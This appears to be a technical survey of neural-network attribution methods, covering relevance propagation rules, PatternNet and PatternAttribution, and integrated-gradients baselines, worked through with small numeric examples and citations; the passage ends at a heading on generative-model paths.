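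The 2016 formula for the direction needs pixels with a mean of zero, but pixel values between 0 and 1 have a positive mean. With equal numbers of raw 4s and 9s, the formula gives the pattern (1, 0, 0) and returns all the relevance to the stem. The paper doesn't state whether the pixels were centred first.

Recoding the pixels also changes the relevance that the z-rule assigns. Bach and colleagues used this rule on digits in 2015, with blank pixels coded as −1 and ink as +1 so that both could provide evidence. Rewritten for this coding, the three-pixel model has weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 and a constant term of 0.1, and it computes the same output for every image. But the blank gap now contributes −0.5 × −1 = 0.5, as much as the stem, because the z-rule measures relevance from zero, which now represents a mid-grey image instead of a black one.

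For the clean 4, the output of 1 is divided as follows:

| Rule | Stem | Gap | Border |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, blank coded as 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z, blank coded as −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 (and 0.1 for the constant) |
| w² | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| z^B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learned direction (covariance) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

How pixel brightness is coded as numbers matters for photographs too. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested five attribution methods on pictures of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark. The methods gave the watermark substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels.

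### Why noise spoils the z-rule first

When pixel i of a linear model's input carries noise ε_i with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the z-rule gives the pixel relevance w_i (x_i + ε_i). This relevance has mean w_i x_i and standard deviation |w_i| σ. For a stroke pixel of value 1, the absolute value of the mean is 1/σ times the standard deviation for any nonzero weight. This ratio is 5 at σ = 0.2 and 1.25 at σ = 0.8.

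A blank pixel has a mean relevance of zero but the same spread as a stroke pixel of equal weight. If that weight is positive, the blank pixel receives more relevance than the stroke pixel in about one in 5,000 draws at σ = 0.2, and in almost one in five at σ = 0.8. Most of a digit image is blank, so at high noise the relevance map fills with speckle.

None of the other maps multiplies the weights by the noisy pixel values. The gradient of a linear model is the same for every input. The w²-rule and the a-rule multiply the output by fixed fractions, so noise makes the whole map stronger or weaker without changing its pattern. In a ReLU network, noise also switches hidden neurons on and off, so the patterns change somewhat. But the maps are stable mostly because of their formulas. The w²-rule credits the uninformative border pixel as steadily as the gap, so stability is weak evidence that a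 rule credits the right pixels.

Training may also have contributed. The paper doesn't report whether a new network was trained at each noise level, but if one was, the noise would have changed the weights. Kindermans and colleagues explained in 2017 that training with noise independent across pixels shrinks the weights, much as a penalty on large weights does. An arbitrary weight on a border pixel would then shrink towards zero. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training makes gradient maps cleaner, and their examples include MNIST.

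Noise also affects the learned rule. Each pixel's noise enters the output through its weight, so every pixel now has some covariance with the output. Suppose the three-pixel model keeps its weights and half of the images are 4s. Learning the direction from noisy images lowers the gap's share from 1 to 0.87 at σ = 0.2 and to 0.57 at σ = 0.8. The stem's share rises to 0.12 and then 0.41. As noise increases, the shares approach those of the w²-rule.

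### Absent ink as evidence

The a+ maps don't highlight the digit, but this doesn't necessarily make them a failure. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) had already argued that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask." In their example, a map that marks every inked pixel of a 3 and nothing else doesn't explain the classification, because those pixels alone are not enough to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The missing strokes on the left are also part of the evidence.

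Bach and colleagues found that the blank top of a 4 received strong positive relevance for the digit 4 and negative relevance for the digit 9. To test whether the networks depended on blank pixels, they flipped these pixels to ink, starting with the most relevant. Over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in the test set, the average score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the threes turned into eights. This showed that the networks did depend on the blank pixels, so Bach and colleagues refused to grade maps by how well they cover the digit.

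Montavon (2016) gets a similar result with the z^B-rule in *Tutorial*, a guide to programming relevance propagation. The map marks two bars beside a 3, where ink would turn it into an 8, and a bar above a 4, where ink would turn it into a 9. For a pixel with a negative weight, the rule's least favourable value is full ink, so a blank pixel is as far from that value as possible. Unlike the z-rule, the z^B-rule gives the same result in both codings.

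Still, not all background is evidence. The gap pixel and the border pixel in the example are both black, and only the data distinguish them. Samek and colleagues note that a classifier can learn the importance of a missing stroke only if the training data contain the relevant digits. If the training data contained no 9s and no other digit with ink in the gap, the gap pixel would always be 0 and its weight would be as arbitrary as the border pixel's. Crediting the gap is therefore correct for a classifier that has learned to separate 4s from 9s, but crediting the border is an error. The w²-rule credits both, so a map that credits the background may be partly right and partly wrong.

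Another method, from *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018), searches for absent evidence directly. It looks for the smallest addition to an image that changes its class, and uses a second network, trained to reconstruct digits, to keep the result realistic. For one image of a 3, this addition is a short horizontal line at the top that would make it a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such a feature a pertinent negative, a term from medicine. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, the missing symptoms support a diagnosis of flu rather than pneumonia. The absence of a pertinent negative is thus evidence for the decision, whereas negative relevance is evidence against it. Dhurandhar and colleagues state that layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't highlight this kind of evidence, which is true of their example but not of the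 method in general, as the maps of Bach and colleagues show.

The search relies on knowing what an absent feature looks like, which in MNIST is a pixel of value 0. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, object that a black pixel in a photograph can itself be meaningful. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. A negative weight on the concept and a positive input from something else can produce such a neuron, as with the gap and the stem in the example.

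To find out whether this happens in networks trained on photographs, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in a late layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the network VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the neuron least. Many of these neurons seem to help separate similar classes, for instance by responding to a Border Collie and being suppressed by features of a Leonberger, another dog breed.

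A relevance map of the Border Collie can't easily show this, because a missing Leonberger snout could have been almost anywhere in the photograph, whereas a missing stroke has a definite place in a roughly centred MNIST digit. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute the map for one class on images of other classes, where the suppressing feature is present. This also works in the three-pixel example, where the z-rule gives (1, −1, 0) for the "4" score on a picture of a 9. The second pixel, which is blank in the 4 and received no relevance there, is filled in the 9 and counts as evidence against "4".

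### Limits of the experiment

Kindermans and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary. It covered one data set and one small network, and they judged the maps by eye. They found it reasonable that the a+ rule concentrates on the centre and marks the gaps of the 4, because that is where the digits differ. But a map can agree with human intuition about digits without matching what the network uses. Bach and colleagues had changed the credited pixels to see how the output responded, but Kindermans and colleagues did not, so the claim that the regions beside a digit matter more than the digit is untested for this network.

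The noise also matters less to the theory because it was drawn separately for each pixel and so, unlike a distractor, has no structure that a filter could cancel. The experiment shows what happens to the z-rule when its assumption of noise-free data fails. It gives little evidence on whether the a+ rule can separate a signal from a distractor that overlaps it, which was the reason for learning a direction. Handwriting contains structured variation, such as slant and stroke width, but nobody knows the correct relevance of each pixel in a real 4. The paper called for experiments on larger networks and more data sets, and for benchmark tasks with a known relevant component. Other groups later built such benchmarks.

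## Learning the signal from data: PatternNet and PatternAttribution

In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues moved from digits to photographs and to a much deeper network. They fitted the signal-plus-distractor model for every neuron to training images and scored the fit. The resulting methods are PatternNet, which shows the estimated signal as an image, and PatternAttribution, which shows a relevance map.

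For one neuron with input x, y now denotes the weighted sum w·x rather than a label in the data set. A signal estimator S maps the input to an estimate of the signal, S(x), and the remainder, x − S(x), is the estimated distractor. The z-rule corresponds to the signal estimator S(x) = x, and the w²-rule to S(x) = w y/(w·w).

### Scoring an estimator by what it discards

Since a true distractor contains no information about y, Kindermans and colleagues measured how well a linear function of the estimated distractor can still predict y:

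ρ(S) = 1 − max_v corr(w·x, v·(x − S(x))).

Least-squares regression gives the vector v that best predicts y linearly from the discarded part. The score is 1 if this regression recovers none of y and 0 if it recovers y completely.

In the running example, x = (y + e, e) and w = (1, −1). If we guess that the pattern is (3, 2), the estimated signal is (3y, 2y) and the discarded part is e − 2y in both features. The absolute correlation between this discarded part and y is 0.89, so ρ is 0.11. The w²-rule discards e + y/2, which has a correlation of 0.45 with y, so its ρ is 0.55. The correct pattern, (1, 0), discards only e, which is uncorrelated with y, so its ρ is 1.

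The z-rule's estimator meets the measure's condition for an optimal estimator without separating anything. It discards nothing, so no readout can find y in the remainder. A further assumption, that the signal is a fixed direction multiplied by y, excludes this estimator in practice. The paper's comparison of ρ across layers also leaves it out.

### The linear estimator

An estimator is optimal under ρ if the discarded part has zero covariance with y. This requires

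Cov(x, y) = Cov(S(x), y).

Now assume that the signal depends linearly on y, so that S(x) = a y. The right-hand side becomes a Var(y), which gives

a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y).

This is the filter-to-pattern conversion from neuroimaging, applied to a single neuron and derived differently. A neuron's bias is constant, so its covariance with any variable is zero and it contributes nothing to the signal.

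### Why a rectifier needs two regimes

A rectifier turns every negative sum into zero, so the weights only have to cancel the distractor on inputs where the sum is positive. The other inputs may have a different signal and distractor, and a single pattern for all inputs would mix the two groups.

The effect appears with the same filter, (1, −1), when the data have two regimes. When y is positive, the input is (y + e, e) as before. When y is negative, it is (e, e − y). The weighted sum is y in both cases. The pattern is (1, 0) in the positive regime and (0, −1) in the negative one, and the linear estimator returns their average, (1/2, −1/2). At the input (3, 2), where y = 1, this gives a relevance of (0.5, 0.5). The correct relevance is (1, 0), because x2 contains only distractor among the inputs that activate the neuron.

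The two-part estimator of Kindermans and colleagues uses a pattern a+ when the sum is positive and a pattern a− otherwise. They split the covariance of x and y into a contribution from each regime and required the signal to match each contribution separately. With E+ for an average over the inputs with a positive sum, the result is

a+ = (E+[x y] − E+[x] E[y]) / (E+[y²] − E+[y] E[y]),

and a− has the same form. In the two-regime example, the formula gives the correct patterns, (1, 0) and (0, −1). (Despite its name, a+ is different from the a+ rule of 2016, which kept a single pattern and dropped the inactive inputs.)

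The formula has a weakness that the paper does not discuss. It subtracts the average of y over all inputs instead of only the active ones, so a distractor with a nonzero mean gets into the pattern. If e has a mean of 1 in the original running example, a+ is (1.80, 0.80), and the relevance for y = 1 is (1.80, −0.80) instead of (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues say the two-part estimator reduces to the linear one when the relation between input and output is linear, but with this formula it does so only if the distractor has zero mean. The 2016 formula had a similar problem. In an appendix to their critique, Sixt and colleagues write the formula with the average of y over the active inputs, which makes it the covariance within the regime and gives (1, 0).

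### How the backward pass changes

Both methods modify the backward pass used to compute a gradient. Ordinarily, each active neuron multiplies the value it receives by its weights and passes the products to its inputs, while inactive neurons pass nothing. PatternNet replaces the weights w with the pattern a+. The result has the same colour channels as the original image and can be viewed as a picture. PatternAttribution replaces the weights with w ⊙ a+, the product of weight and pattern for each input, so it produces contributions to the output.

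The small network from the discussion of the z-rule illustrates the steps. Its hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2), and its output is 2 h1 + h2. On data from the running example, the hidden neurons have the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The output has no rectifier, so the linear estimator is enough. It gives the pattern (0.4, 0.2) over h1 and h2. Elementwise multiplication by the weights (2, 1) turns this into (0.8, 0.2).

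At the input (3, 2) the output is 4, so h1 receives 3.2 and h2 receives 0.8. The first neuron passes everything to x1 and the second to x2, so the map is (3.2, 0.8), compared with (6, −2) under the z-rule. Each hidden neuron added 2 to the output at this input, but PatternAttribution gives h1 four fifths because h1 accounts for four fifths of the output's variance over the whole data set. Like the earlier a-rule, it learns fractions from the data and applies the same fractions to every input.

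Because the fractions are fixed, the relevance in the finished map also need not sum to the network's output, even though the shares add up at each active neuron, where w·a+ = 1. At the input (1, 2), h1 is inactive and the output of 2 comes entirely from h2. PatternAttribution still assigns 1.6 to h1, where the closed rectifier blocks it, leaving a map of (0, 0.4).

### VGG-16 and ImageNet

The experiments used VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and three dense layers, in which each neuron takes input from the whole layer below. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kindermans and colleagues fitted the signal estimators on the first half of the training set and the readout vectors v on the second half, and reported results on the 50,000 validation images.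 Fitting the patterns took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each map required no more computation than an ordinary backward pass.

Random directions served as the baseline for ρ and removed almost none of the correlation. The weight direction, which the w²-rule assumes, did somewhat better than random directions in the first layer but only a little better in the higher layers. The two fitted estimators removed much more correlation in every layer. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and the two-part estimator was best in the dense layers. The paper concludes that VGG-16 operates largely in the regime where distractors determine the weights.

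That conclusion is reasonable for the comparison between weights and fitted patterns, but the difference between the two fitted estimators is harder to interpret. Both solve the same covariance equation, so both should score 1 if y is the weighted sum, as in the definition of ρ. The linear estimator could score lower because it was tested on new images, or because the discarded part was correlated with the neuron's output after the rectifier instead of the weighted sum. In the two-regime example, the linear estimator scores 1 against the sum but 0.85 against the rectified output, while the two-part estimator scores 1 against both.

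The second experiment tested whole maps by deleting parts of the image. Each image was divided into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which were ranked by their total relevance. Starting with the most relevant, up to 100 patches (about 16 per cent of the image) were each replaced with their mean colour. The experiment tracked the predicted probability of the class that the network had originally chosen. A faster fall in this probability counts in favour of the map.

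The two-part estimator produced the fastest fall by a large margin, and a random order of patches produced the slowest. Between these, the linear estimator did poorly, the weight direction did better, and the z-rule's estimator did slightly better again. This ranking contradicted the theory, because the linear estimator had a much higher ρ than the weight direction throughout the network. So a better account of the data at each neuron doesn't guarantee a better map, at least by the standard of this deletion test.

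These results are now mainly of historical interest. They concern one network, and the theory covers only neurons that take weighted sums, optionally followed by a rectifier, max-pooling or a softmax. It does not directly cover the attention layers of current large models.

### What linear correlation misses

A discarded part can depend completely on y and still be uncorrelated with it. In the two-regime example, the linear estimator discards e + |y|/2 in both features. This term grows with the size of y, but positive and negative values of the same size raise it equally, so its correlation with y is zero. The linear estimator therefore gets a perfect score while assigning half of the relevance to the wrong feature.

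This was part of the reason for the two-part estimator. Kindermans and colleagues say that information about whether the neuron fired would otherwise remain in the distractor. But two regimes only account for the bend at zero. If the signal curves within the positive regime, or if the distractor becomes more variable as y grows, a linear readout can again miss the dependence. A nonlinear readout would be a stricter test, though a flexible enough one might detect dependence for any estimator that is linear in y.

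### Neurons fitted one at a time

Fitting each neuron separately can fail even without rectifiers. Let the running example's data pass through two linear neurons,

h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2,

and let the output be h1 − 2 h2. The network computes x1 − x2, exactly like the single neuron with weights (1, −1), so the correct relevance for y = 1 is still (1, 0).

The method works at the output, where only h1 varies with y and so receives all the relevance. At h1, however, the sum is y + 2e, and its pattern describes everything that varies with this sum, including the distractor that the next layer removes. The pattern is (0.6, 0.4), and PatternAttribution returns the same values as the map, so the suppressor, x2, gets 40 per cent of the relevance.

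So splitting the same function over two layers changes the attribution. The z-rule is at least consistent, since it gives (3, −2) at the input (3, 2) for both networks. The fitted pattern is correct for h1 alone. The error arises because h1's distractor includes a part that only the output neuron cancels, and each neuron is fitted without information about the layers above it. Fitting all the neurons jointly to the final output would address this, but the method would no longer be PatternAttribution.

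Another problem appears where a network's output is flat. In *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) built a network on similar two-feature data whose output rises with the signal up to 1 and then stays at 1. There, a rectifier is closed, so PatternAttribution assigns zero to both features, although the signal produced the output. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the input, credits the signal but also the feature that contains only distractor. Their hybrid averages PatternAttribution's backward pass along the same path and avoids both failures.

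In a linear model, the hybrid multiplies the result of integrated gradients by the pattern. With a reference of zero, the running example gives (3, 0) at the input (3, 2). The suppressor receives no relevance, but the relevance of x1 still includes its distractor of 2, so the total is 3 while the output is 1. Schwarzenberg and Castle left open whether the hybrid gives the same map for networks that compute the same function. It doesn't, because the two-layer network above computes the same function as the linear model but gives the map (1.8, 0.8).

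In their own deletion test on VGG-16, the hybrid beat nine other methods, although they caution that the ranking depends on the settings of methods with adjustable parameters. PatternAttribution performed about as well as several methods missing from the 2017 comparison, such as a version of SmoothGrad with squared gradients.

### Do the maps depend on the later layers?

Sixt and colleagues ran three tests on PatternAttribution and other propagation methods, using VGG-16 and 200 validation images. First, they requested the map for a random class instead of the correct one. Second, they replaced the network's weights with random values, starting from the last layer. Third, they placed random relevance at a chosen layer, propagated it down, and compared the results from different random starts. The third test directly measures how much information from higher layers survives propagation.

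PatternAttribution belonged to the group that failed. The maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical, with a structural similarity close to 1, while methods outside this group scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Different random starts ended in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Convergence was slower than under the z+ rule but still exponential. In one example, randomising the last layer only reversed the sign of the map.

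Sixt and colleagues proved that this must happen under the z+ rule, whose fractions are never negative. The proof does not apply to PatternAttribution, whose fractions can be negative. Sixt and colleagues instead offer an explanation for PatternNet. A neuron's pattern is, up to scaling, its weight vector multiplied by the covariance matrix of its inputs. This multiplication turns any vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. Each pattern is therefore the result of one step of power iteration, a standard method that finds this direction by repeating the multiplication many times.

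In the running example, the data vary most along about (0.85, 0.53). The filters (1, −1), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) span 135 degrees, but their patterns, which point along (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 1), span only 45 degrees. The same compression occurs in VGG-16. For almost all of its pattern matrices, the largest singular value, which measures the strength of the dominant direction, was more than six times the second largest. When the backward pass multiplies many such matrices together, a single direction dominates the product.

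Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that this may even be desirable for PatternNet, since its purpose is to recover a signal direction. They have no proof for PatternAttribution because they could not analyze the multiplication of patterns by weights, and they say that their account of the convergence rests on observations of a single set of patterns. They did establish that the maps hardly depended on the later layers in this network. This is still a serious problem for a method that is supposed to explain the network's decision, because the last layers determine the class.

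The finding also weakens the 2017 deletion result. Most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a map can mark the right object without depending on the class. Deleting that object lowers the probability of the correct class even if the map would look the same for another class. For the same reason, the crispness of the maps is weak evidence.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more charitable interpretation of such methods in general. It proposes that their maps represent the input information that the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. This is close to the 2017 distinction between signal and attribution. If this interpretation is right, insensitivity to the class is less surprising, and a reader should not treat the values as shares of the output.

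### Patterns for concept directions

The distinction between filter and pattern has proved useful when applied to a single layer of a network, which is simpler because patterns don't have to be chained through many layers. Researchers often represent a concept, such as a plaster in a photograph of skin, by a direction in the layer's activations. They usually find this direction by training a linear classifier to tell activations with the concept from activations without it, then taking the classifier's weight vector, which is a filter.

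In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) follow the decomposition of Kindermans and colleagues and replace the filter with a pattern. They regress each activation on the concept label, which gives Cov(activation, label) / Var(label). For a binary label, the pattern points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The label comes from outside the network, so the result doesn't depend on how well some neuron has learned to detect the concept.

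Pahde and colleagues could check the directions because they had inserted concepts themselves, such as a timestamp in pictures of skin lesions. Comparing the activations for the same picture with and without the timestamp gives the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on three data sets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter. The filter was better at detecting the concept, as the theory predicts, and they recommend it for that purpose.

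The choice between pattern and filter matters when someone wants to stop a network from using a concept. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the concept direction. In VGG-16, correction with the pattern reduced the share of relevance on the timestamp from 0.62 to 0.26, while the best of four filters reduced it only to 0.54. In two other architectures the share hardly changed under any method (from 0.30 to 0.28 and from 0.55 to 0.52 with the pattern), and in one of them accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 0.84 to 0.76. These shares were computed with layer-wise relevance propagation, so they depend on its assumptions about the data.

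Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out the generative model behind this use of patterns. In their model, an activation z is the sum of an intended concept along one direction, an unwanted concept along another direction v, which is the pattern, and noise. The unwanted concept has no effect on a linear output w·z exactly when w·v = 0. Making w orthogonal to the filter does not guarantee this. They assume that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate v. If it doesn't, the difference between the averages also includes whatever varies with it.

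They tested this with a bird classifier whose training pictures always showed waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. To make the classifier use the bird, they penalised a direction representing the background. With the direction that best detects the background, accuracy in the worst group (for example, waterbirds on land) was only about 61 to 63 per cent. Accuracy rose quickly as they moved the direction towards the difference of averages and levelled off around it. Fel and colleagues also apply the distinction to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features. The encoder works as a filter that computes how active a feature is, and the decoder works as a pattern that writes the feature back into the activations.

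In language models, the weight vector and the pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 linear classifiers trained on the activations of two models. The pattern was almost the same vector as the difference of averages, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99, but it was far from the weight vector, with medians of 0.30 and 0.23.

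Adding a direction to a model's activations can also change what the model writes, which is known as steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between a filter and the difference of averages, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They compared steering effects when each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, detection worked best towards the filter end and steering worked best towards the difference of averages. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector changed the answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as steering with the difference of averages.

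Sentiment fitted the theory less well. An intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker found the direction and tested steering on the same kind of text. A pattern describes how activations vary with a concept in a particular set of texts, so it can be the wrong direction for other kinds of text.

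## The baseline image in integrated gradients

Deep Taylor rules need a root point for every neuron. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which needs only one reference input, called the baseline, for the whole network. For images, the baseline is usually all black.

The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x and averages the gradient of the output f along the way. Pixel j receives

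(x_j − x'_j) × (average of ∂f/∂x_j along the line).

In practice, 20 to 300 points on the line are enough for a good approximation.

Averaging the gradient helps when the output levels off. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no relevance. On the line from the baseline x = 0 to the input x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a relevance of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

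The relevances of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. This holds because each small step along the line from x' to x changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times its change, and these changes add up to f(x) − f(x'). If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the relevances add up to approximately f(x).

The gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its layers compute it. So integrated gradients gives the same map for the single neuron with weights (1, −1) and for a two-layer network that computes the same function, whereas PatternAttribution gave them different maps.

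### The baseline as a distractor

The gradient of a linear model is w at every point, so its average along the line is also w. The relevance of feature j is

w_j (x_j − x'_j).

The correct relevance is the weight times the signal, w_j (x_j − d_j), where d is the distractor. The baseline therefore corresponds to the distractor, as the root point did for a single neuron. In the running example, with w = (1, −1) and the input (3, 2), a zero baseline gives (3, −2), the same as the z-rule. Setting the baseline to the true distractor, (2, 2), gives the correct relevance, (1, 0).

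Wilming and colleagues published a different result for the linear case. Their formula contains a difference of squares, w_j (x_j² − x'_j²)/2, which doesn't follow from the definition. With a zero baseline, it would give (4.5, −2) in the running example, which adds up to 2.5 instead of 1. They also concluded that the suppressor receives relevance whatever the baseline. But by the formula derived above, the suppressor's relevance is zero when its baseline and input values are equal.

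For a fixed baseline, though, their conclusion holds for almost every input, because the distractor varies. The baseline (2, 2) is right only when e = 2. For y = 1 and e = −2, the input is (−1, −2), and the same baseline gives the attribution (−3, 4). A baseline that is right for every input has to change with the input. PatternAttribution's root point, x − a (w·x), does change, but computing it requires the pattern a, which has to be estimated from data.

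Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. This isn't enough to determine the map, since (5, 5) also has an output of zero and gives (−2, 3). They describe a similar problem in image classifiers. A picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation can score zero for "elephant", but as a baseline it could leave traces of itself in the elephant's map. They therefore also ask that the baseline contain no signal, and suggest a black image or an image of noise.

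A black image contains neither signal nor distractor, so using it as the baseline makes the surroundings count as signal along with the building. In Montavon and colleagues' picture, only the building is blurred, so the surroundings are not counted as signal.

The axioms behind integrated gradients don't determine which baseline to use. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the straight line is the only path that always gives equal relevance to features with equal values and interchangeable roles, but this result holds for any baseline, as does completeness.

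### Why dark pixels receive no credit

A pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline receives no relevance, because the factor x_j − x'_j is zero. With a black baseline, no black pixel receives relevance, however strongly the output depends on it. Kavak and Wachinger (2026) call this baseline blindness in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that integrated gradients gives no relevance to features that equal their baseline value. With a black baseline, the map for a photograph of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. The paper's medical example is a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but a baseline of all zeros gives it no relevance.

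Using a baseline of another colour only moves the problem to other pixels. The earlier three-pixel model for telling a 4 from a 9 computes x_s − x_g + 0.2 x_b from the stem, the gap and the border. For a clean 4, which is white on the stem and black elsewhere, a black baseline gives relevances of (1, 0, 0). A white baseline gives (0, 1, −0.2), so the stem receives no relevance. The totals differ because the model outputs 0 for the black image and 0.2 for the white one.

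The choice of baseline also matters in deep networks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet images with a test that inserts and deletes pixels in order of relevance. The score (higher is better) was 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input.

### Two networks that differ by a constant

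In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested what happens to relevance maps when only the pixel coding changes. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST digits, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. A second network received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0.

The second network differed from the first only in its first-layer biases, which were set to b2 = b1 − w·m to cancel the shift m in its inputs. The two networks therefore had the same outputs and gradients for every digit, and both were 98.3 per cent accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the maps should be the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

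| Method | Map after the shift |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), PatternNet | Same |
| Gradient times input | Changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition with a zero root point (z-rule) | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | Changed |
| Integrated gradients, baseline filled with the lowest pixel value | Same |

In the running example, subtracting 2 from both features changes the input from (3, 2) to (1, 0). The model needs no new bias because the shift cancels in x1 − x2. With a zero baseline, the attribution changes from (3, −2) to (1, 0), which is the correct map, but only by accident. Shifting the original features by (−3, −7) instead changes the input to (0, −5) and the model to x1 − x2 − 4. The output is still 1, but a zero baseline now gives (0, 5), with all the relevance on the suppressor.

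A suitable shift can produce any pair of relevances. Kindermans and colleagues used this to put a hand-drawn cat into the map of a digit. They calculated the shift that would make the cat appear when the gradient is multiplied by the input, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. The cat also appeared in the maps of integrated gradients, even with the black baseline that had passed the first test. The shift now differed from pixel to pixel, so a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original black image. PatternAttribution's map did not change.

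The experiment is less damaging to integrated gradients than it may seem, because an all-zero baseline is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second, so the two maps compare the input with different images. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) explains that the map stays the same if one converts the input, the baseline and the model together, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Adding the shift to the baseline as well would therefore have removed the cat. The real weakness is that people habitually specify the baseline by a number, such as 0, without considering what that number represents in the data.

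PatternAttribution passed because its patterns come from covariances, and adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. But its published formula for rectified neurons is not a true covariance, so a shift can change the pattern, as in the earlier example of a distractor with a nonzero mean. Since the maps were identical, Kindermans and colleagues probably reused the patterns or computed them differently.

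### Baselines drawn from a distribution

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) proposed expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from a distribution, usually the training images, instead of using a single baseline. Each step picks a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, so one average covers both the baselines and the points along each line.

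Sturmfels and colleagues compared several kinds of baseline and argued that each contains an assumption about the data and about what it means for a feature to be missing. In a linear model with weights w, averaging over baselines with mean μ gives feature j a relevance of w_j (x_j − μ_j), which depends on the baseline distribution only through its mean.

The table applies their baselines to the input (3, 2), on the assumption that the two features range from −5 to 5 and are neighbouring pixels. Blurring therefore replaces each value with the average of the two.

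| Baseline | Value or mean | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest permitted image | (−5, −5) | (8, −7) |
| Blurred input | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Uniform noise | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Training data | (0, 0) | (3, −2) |
| Gaussian noise centred on the input | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |

Using training examples as baselines gives the same result as using uniform noise, even though the training data contain the correct correlation between x1 and x2. Expected gradients draws its baselines independently of the input, so the distractor in a random training example is unrelated to the e = 2 in this input. A better model of the data distribution therefore doesn't help if the method uses only the distribution's mean.

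Baselines drawn from noise centred on the input give zero relevance on average, because the model's average output at the baselines equals its output at the input. In a deep network the relevance generally doesn't cancel completely, and Sturmfels and colleagues show that the result resembles SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input. The blurred baseline gives the same map as the w²-rule here. This baseline counts fine detail as signal, and Sturmfels and colleagues warn that it favours pixels that differ from their neighbours.

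Averaging also does not eliminate baseline blindness. In a linear model, pixels that match the average colour now receive no relevance, instead of black pixels. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This may be because, in the linear formula, any background pixel with a nonzero weight receives relevance if it differs from its average.

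Sturmfels and colleagues also ran deletion tests on 1,000 images. Baselines using training images or uniform noise did better than most others when the tests deleted single pixels, but the blurred baseline did equally well when the tests deleted pixels by blurring them. They did not name a best baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) summarises later work, including methods that construct sets of baselines and weight the candidates. These methods also require choosing which candidates to include.

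### Paths through generative models

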